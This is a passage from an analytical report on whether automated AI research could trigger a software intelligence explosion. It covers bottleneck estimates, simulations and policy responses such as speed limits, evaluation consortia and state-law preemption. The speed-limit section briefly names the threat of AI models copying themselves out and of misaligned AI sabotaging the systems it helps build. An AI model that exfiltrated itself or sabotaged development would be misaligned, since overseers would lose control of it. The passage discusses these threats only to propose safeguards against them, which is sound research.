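- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever they have in abundance.
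- Developers can choose whichever line of research needs the least compute.

He also thinks a cap below ten is implausible, because unlimited expert labour could improve experiments in so many ways. He bases this argument on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck matters little early on but a lot once AI labour exceeds the human contribution by about 100,000 times. The 2025 paper effectively assumed a ρ of 0, which he now thinks is probably a bit high. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. This is a stricter test than the one used for the 30% to 60% estimate, which required acceleration but set no minimum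 size, so the lower figure need not mean that he changed his mind.

#### Can labour replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that companies used much more compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that labour and compute can largely replace each other, which corresponds to a positive ρ.

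Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models, so each one gets more expensive as models grow. The elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. Efficiency gains don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because frontier models grow as efficiency improves. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank over the past decade because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good argument that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments, though the number of researchers also grew quickly over that period.

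The data cannot settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but variation could badly distort the second result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is persuasive here, because researchers would learn more by deliberately varying compute and labour than by reanalysing records like these.

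#### Did past progress depend on scale?

Growing hardware may also have helped by letting researchers look for good algorithms at scales nobody had yet explored. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older and newer designs at several sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times less efficient at reaching a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, the choice between two common training methods made about the same difference at every size.

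This supports the cut that Eth and Davidson made for fixed hardware, because part of what looks like progress in ideas came from using those ideas on bigger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from the same research that efficiency in the main phase of training grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or doubles about every 21 and 9 months. The small-scale rate is probably too low as a forecast, since hardware after ASARA would be fixed at a very large scale. But the extra gains from moving up in scale would stop.

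### Would training runs take too long?

The most capable models take months to train. If that remains true, and each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, training time will limit how fast the feedback loop can run, which r does not account for.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each run takes k times as long as the one before, the total time for all of them is

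2 + 2k + 2k² + … = 2 / (1 − k) months.

With k = 0.9 the whole series takes 20 months, and with k = 0.75 it takes 8 months. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would lengthen the path from ASARA to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. The authors conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, and they note that a delay would give society time to prepare.

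The sum is correct, but k is an assumption. Cutting a run by a quarter uses up a 1.33-fold gain in efficiency. A generation that doubles efficiency provides more than that, but one that adds only 20% does not provide enough. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that keeping r above 1 might take all of the efficiency gains, leaving none to shorten runs. Runs also couldn't keep getting shorter if each had a fixed minimum time, a possibility Ord raised. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning between long runs, and a fast race would give them a strong reason to do so.

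### How large would the explosion be?

An r above 1 establishes that progress would accelerate, but not for how long. Davidson and Thomas Houlden took up that question in August 2025 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation has three main parameters:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster when ASARA arrives, with a median of 8.
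- **Returns to research.** The value of r at that point is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limits of software.** There is room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent overall rate.

A less important fourth parameter accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. For the first parameter, they define ASARA as AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys and a simple economic model mostly suggested a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, but they chose a lower median to be cautious.

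Their route to r is easier to follow than the one in the earlier paper, because they put a number on each step.

| Step | Resulting r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | Historical data |
| Better training also yields more capable models | 2.8 | Judgement, guided by small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Gains after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
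| Hardware stays at one scale | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Easier improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 | Extrapolation from a guess about the limits |

The adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving r close to its starting value. A modest change to any one of them would move the median below 1.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. They measure progress at the recent overall rate and attribute half of it to compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. The 60% estimate depends less on r than it may seem, because an initial eightfold speed-up in software alone produces four years of overall progress per year, and progress can slow somewhat and still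 exceed three. Exceeding ten years requires progress to keep accelerating and the limits on software improvement to be far off.

The simulation also assumes that no one pauses to check the systems for safety or to understand what they have built. The authors acknowledge that their estimate of the distance to the limits is largely guesswork.

#### Comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that the scenario's plausibility may depend on whether a software intelligence explosion can happen. The scenario's forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI unaided, then shortened that time to account for AI speeding up the work. This method relied less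 on r. They expected a fivefold speed-up from an AI that codes as well as the best human coders, and a 417-fold one from a superhuman AI researcher.

Davidson and Houlden place this forecast towards the aggressive end of their range. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario. The two forecasts differ mainly in speed. In both, AI research accelerates sharply once AI can do it, and neither is based on direct evidence from a fully automated laboratory.

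### The feedback loop in 2026

Researchers have since estimated these returns for language models. Tadepalli lists an estimate by Ho and Whitfill of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Tadepalli's own estimate, for the efficiency of running models, is lower, at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on efficiency doubling about every 9 months while staff at leading companies doubles about every 10. The second condition in Tadepalli's model, that AI take over new research tasks fast enough, looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations also leave out the two objections above, because they do not model compute for experiments or for training.

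The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in those simulations. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, though some cover only training and others cover all software gains. At Tadepalli's rate of staff growth, the lowest estimate implies an r of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7. Measuring this rate better would do more to settle the question than refining the models further.

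AI is taking on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. By one estimate, slightly less than half of the growth comes from software and the rest from increases in compute, which would stop in the scenario Eth and Davidson describe.

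Cunningham and colleagues use more direct evidence to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. By their calculation, progress would accelerate without further growth in compute or staff if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure is below the threshold but rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

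Both percentages are rough. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and faster coding speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt that ends when those gains run out. For instance, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI labour.

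## Policy proposals and public commentary

It may be too late to prepare for a software intelligence explosion once clear signs of one appear, so Eth and Davidson end their 2025 paper with four proposals, which they call preliminary. AI companies could adopt them voluntarily, or governments could require them.

### Limiting the pace of automated research

Companies would measure their software progress and disclose the results to trusted outsiders. Estimates of r currently depend on measurements that a few groups, such as OpenAI and Epoch AI, choose to publish. Anyone judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate also needs to know whether its progress is about to speed up.

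Before training or releasing a model, companies would assess how much AI research it could automate, much as they already assess risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Testers would give the model the best tools available, because a poorly equipped model can look less capable than it is. Companies could also track how much AI raises their employees' productivity and project the trend forward.

The most specific proposal is a speed limit. A company would commit not to build systems that push software progress across the field past a set pace, for example five times the recent one, until it had three safeguards in place:

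- security strong enough to stop both hackers backed by a major state and AI models trying to copy themselves out;
- alignment, containment and monitoring methods that prevent a misaligned AI from sabotaging the systems it helps to develop;
- oversight that the public can follow, with outsiders signing off on high-stakes decisions.

Eth and Davidson also recommend whistleblower protection and a company culture that treats safety as more than a formality. They expect such policies to reinforce one another, because a developer is more willing to hold back if it can verify that its rivals aren't speeding ahead. Verification would have to work between parties that don't trust each other, and outsiders can't easily observe software progress.

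Five times the recent pace means a doubling about every five weeks. Eth and Davidson expect close to that pace from ASARA, so the limit would take effect at roughly the point where AI can do all of AI research. If ASARA instead brought the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden later used as their median, a company could exceed the limit with a single model, and would notice too late if it only tracked its pace. The tests on new models are therefore essential to the speed limit.

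The limit also needs an agreed baseline. The highest recent estimate of efficiency gains in language models implies nearly six times as many doublings a year as the lowest, which is more than the proposal's factor of five. Using one measure throughout would solve much of this problem, although companies would have an incentive to choose a favorable one. It is also unclear what a company should do if its rivals push the whole field past the limit.

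Anthropic adopted a simpler restraint on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought even this short delay could limit the recursive part of self-improvement.

A fixed delay doesn't require anyone to measure the pace of progress, but it stays the same length even when progress is alarmingly fast. It sets a minimum time for each round of the feedback loop, which on Ord's analysis rules out infinite growth by a finite date. But a 14-day minimum would still allow 26 rounds a year, and older models could continue the research during each delay.

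On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits address the danger of AI that nobody can control, which a speed limit on progress would only postpone.

### An international consortium for testing AI

The earlier *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new body to coordinate AI developers, governments and the independent organisations that test AI systems. Eth was one of 15 authors, but the paper credits others with its direction and most of the writing, so it is weaker evidence of Eth's own views than the paper with Davidson.

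The authors use "societal-scale risks" to mean threats to large social systems, such as supply chains and financial markets, or widespread harm to nations and other large groups. Their partial list of independent evaluators in September 2023 had six names. They thought these evaluators focused on extreme risks and neglected others. Without coordination, several groups might test for deception while none studied how AI could concentrate power.

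They also feared a race to the bottom. If the law required an accredited evaluator to approve each AI system before release, the least demanding evaluators would win the most business, because approval from any of them would be worth the same to a developer. Countries could likewise attract AI companies with lax rules while the rest of the world shares the risk.

The consortium would sit between governments and evaluators:

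1. It would certify a limited number of evaluators for each type of risk, with independent experts choosing among the competitors.
2. Governments could then require developers to have certified evaluators test their systems before release.
3. An evaluator that found a dangerous new capability would quickly alert other evaluators and developers.
4. The consortium would coordinate the response, which might include a joint pause, and update its standards.

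Evaluators would search the most advanced systems for unanticipated dangers. Systems somewhat behind the frontier would face equally rigorous tests, but evaluators could rely on established methods. The consortium would sort systems mainly by scale, including the compute used in training. Fast software progress would weaken this criterion, as it would any compute threshold, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to update the criteria often and to consider factors other than scale.

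Their precedents include Quality Assurance International, which inspects organic farms and can withhold its label. They acknowledge that the comparison fails in one respect, because countries can keep out falsely labelled food even if another country accepts it, but an unsafe AI system built outside the consortium could harm its members.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that a developer's own staff are best placed to test what its systems can do, partly because outsiders may not understand the systems' novel components. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sensitive nuclear sites despite similar difficulties. This is a good answer to the claim that outside inspection is impractical. But the agency's authority comes from treaties, and the consortium would need the cooperation of companies and governments before it had comparable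 authority.

The authors also worry that developers could turn the consortium into a lobbying group, that it might set standards it couldn't enforce, and that it could fall behind the technology if AI companies outbid it for experts. They accept that a national body would be easier to set up, and they care more about coordination than about which institution does it.

Governments have since built part of this by establishing a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Shared methods should make tests easier to compare, but they don't remove a private evaluator's incentive to please the developers who hire it.

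### Eth's public commentary

Eth describes his X account, which had about 11,000 followers in June 2026, as "pro-America, pro-tech, and pro-AI safety". He also posts on Bluesky, where he describes his content as "AI alignment & memes" and quotes a chatbot's praise for his humour. In July 2025, he joked that Mark Zuckerberg's $300 million estate in Hawaii cost about a third as much as an AI researcher (Eth, 2025). Posts like this are not evidence of his views on policy.

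His serious posts are short and often give a conclusion with little argument. In the traceable ones, he gives no date for human-level AI and no probability of catastrophe, and he takes no position on chip export controls, the California safety bill SB 1047, or the AI industry's campaign spending and its fight with the New York politician Alex Bores. The bill and the spending are still part of the political setting for the proposals above.

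#### The pace of progress

Some forecasters think human-level AI will arrive by about 2030 or else much later, because companies can't keep increasing compute at the current rate for much longer. Eth disagreed in May 2025. He cited Epoch AI's finding that better training algorithms had contributed about half as much to progress in language models as growth in compute. On that basis, algorithms account for a third of progress, so a halt in compute growth would slow progress to a third of its previous rate. He considered this slowdown substantial but too small to justify "2030 or bust".

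He called the calculation naive, and it does assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this assumption. If efficiency without more compute improved only at the slower rate estimated for small models, overall progress would slow about sevenfold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for developers who already have enormous amounts of hardware, but it makes a long delay after 2030 more plausible than Eth's figure does.

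In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Eth wrote that the model had fallen short of the company's hype but matched the existing trend exactly. He advised readers to discount OpenAI's future claims while still expecting fast progress. AI systems have since continued to take on longer and harder tasks, which supports his view so far. But the trend he extrapolated depended on rapidly growing compute, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

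#### China and the timing of a pause

Eth's clearest comment on international competition concerns *AI 2027*. In one version of that scenario, the United States pauses the most dangerous AI development and humanity survives. In April 2025, Eth argued that the pause worked because it came after roughly human-level AI but before superintelligence, which he said many readers had missed. He wrote that an earlier pause would have given up America's lead for nothing, and everyone would have died.

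This is an interpretation of a fictional scenario, so it doesn't establish when Eth would want a real pause. The reasoning is that a leading country can stop without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts, so it should save that time for when safety research on very capable systems is most useful.

Someone who favours an earlier pause could reply that a plan requiring near-perfect timing is unlikely to work. Eth's own research partly supports this reply. If software progress accelerates after ASARA, the period between human-level AI and superintelligence could last only months, and governments might not recognise it until it was nearly over. The kind of disclosure and testing Eth and Davidson propose would make a late pause more realistic, but only if they were in place beforehand.

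#### State laws and federal preemption

SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI to be able to shut down the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to California's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said it could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models.

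Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, dismissed this reason in his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that opponents had mostly demanded that the bill leave small models alone, and that nobody was lobbying for stricter rules on them. His criticism of the politics is fair, but Newsom's technical point has some merit, for the same reason that Eth and Davidson think compute thresholds are not enough. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a new bill focused on AI in high-risk settings.

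Other opponents thought the bill went too far. From the New World, a newsletter, warned that the bill would entrench large companies through compliance costs and unfairly burden open-source developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the amendments kept the original bill's new regulator in all but name. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. Eth and Davidson proposed many similar measures six months later. Alexander doubted that a weaker bill would win over the industry, since supporters had already made many concessions.

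In 2025 the dispute moved to Congress, where Republicans proposed a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The proposal would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. On 26 May 2025, Eth wrote that he was "surprised and pleased" that Amodei had hinted at opposing the ban. He gave no further reasoning in the post.

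The Cato Institute argues for federal preemption of state AI laws. States had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and passed over 160 laws, and AI almost always involves interstate commerce. Cato argues that a patchwork of state rules could undermine the light regulation that helped America lead in the internet era. The proposal's main weakness was that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged universal preemption probably unnecessary for now and suggested that Congress begin with national security risks.

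Supporters cut the ban to five years and tied it to broadband funding, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that, by November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill.

Frontier developers operate nationwide, so a single federal version of Eth and Davidson's proposals would make more sense than fifty state versions. But if Congress blocked state laws without passing its own, the proposals would depend on companies adopting them voluntarily.

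#### The AI industry's super PAC

The industry also tried to influence who writes these laws. In August 2025, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. In its official filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and spending $11 million.

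One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-sponsored legislation to regulate AI. Guardrails Alliance (2026) counted $2.86 million in spending against Bores by AI-aligned groups through May 2026, and $4.16 million supporting him. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, reported in June that Bores had gained support after the attacks. Piper wrote before the race was decided, so the article is evidence of a backlash but does not show whether Bores won.

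Alexander had expected the strategy to succeed because, by his account in Astral Codex Ten, a similar effort backed by the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had basically worked in 2024. Bores's race suggests that attacks can draw attention and money to a candidate who wants to regulate AI. But the group has also endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needs rules, in May 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

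#### Marc Andreessen and accelerationism

Accelerationists want to develop technology as fast as possible and see most attempts to slow it as harmful. Andreessen set out this view in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Meyer (2023) describes the manifesto as a political document in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's central argument about AI in the manifesto is that slowing it down causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

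Eth criticised Andreessen in November 2025 for mocking the pope, who had urged AI developers to exercise moral discernment. Eth took the mockery as a sign of dogmatic opposition to any work on reducing AI risk. A few flippant posts are weak evidence for that, and Eth's reply does not address Andreessen's argument about lost benefits.

Eth is closer to the accelerationists on some points than this exchange suggests. In 2017 he preferred speeding up protective technologies to slowing down risky ones. The speed limit he proposed with Davidson in 2025 would restrain AI development only once it was moving several times faster than before, and only until safeguards were ready. An accelerationist could object that safeguards might take years, and that the delay would harm patients waiting for new treatments. Eth and Davidson don't estimate how long the delay would last.
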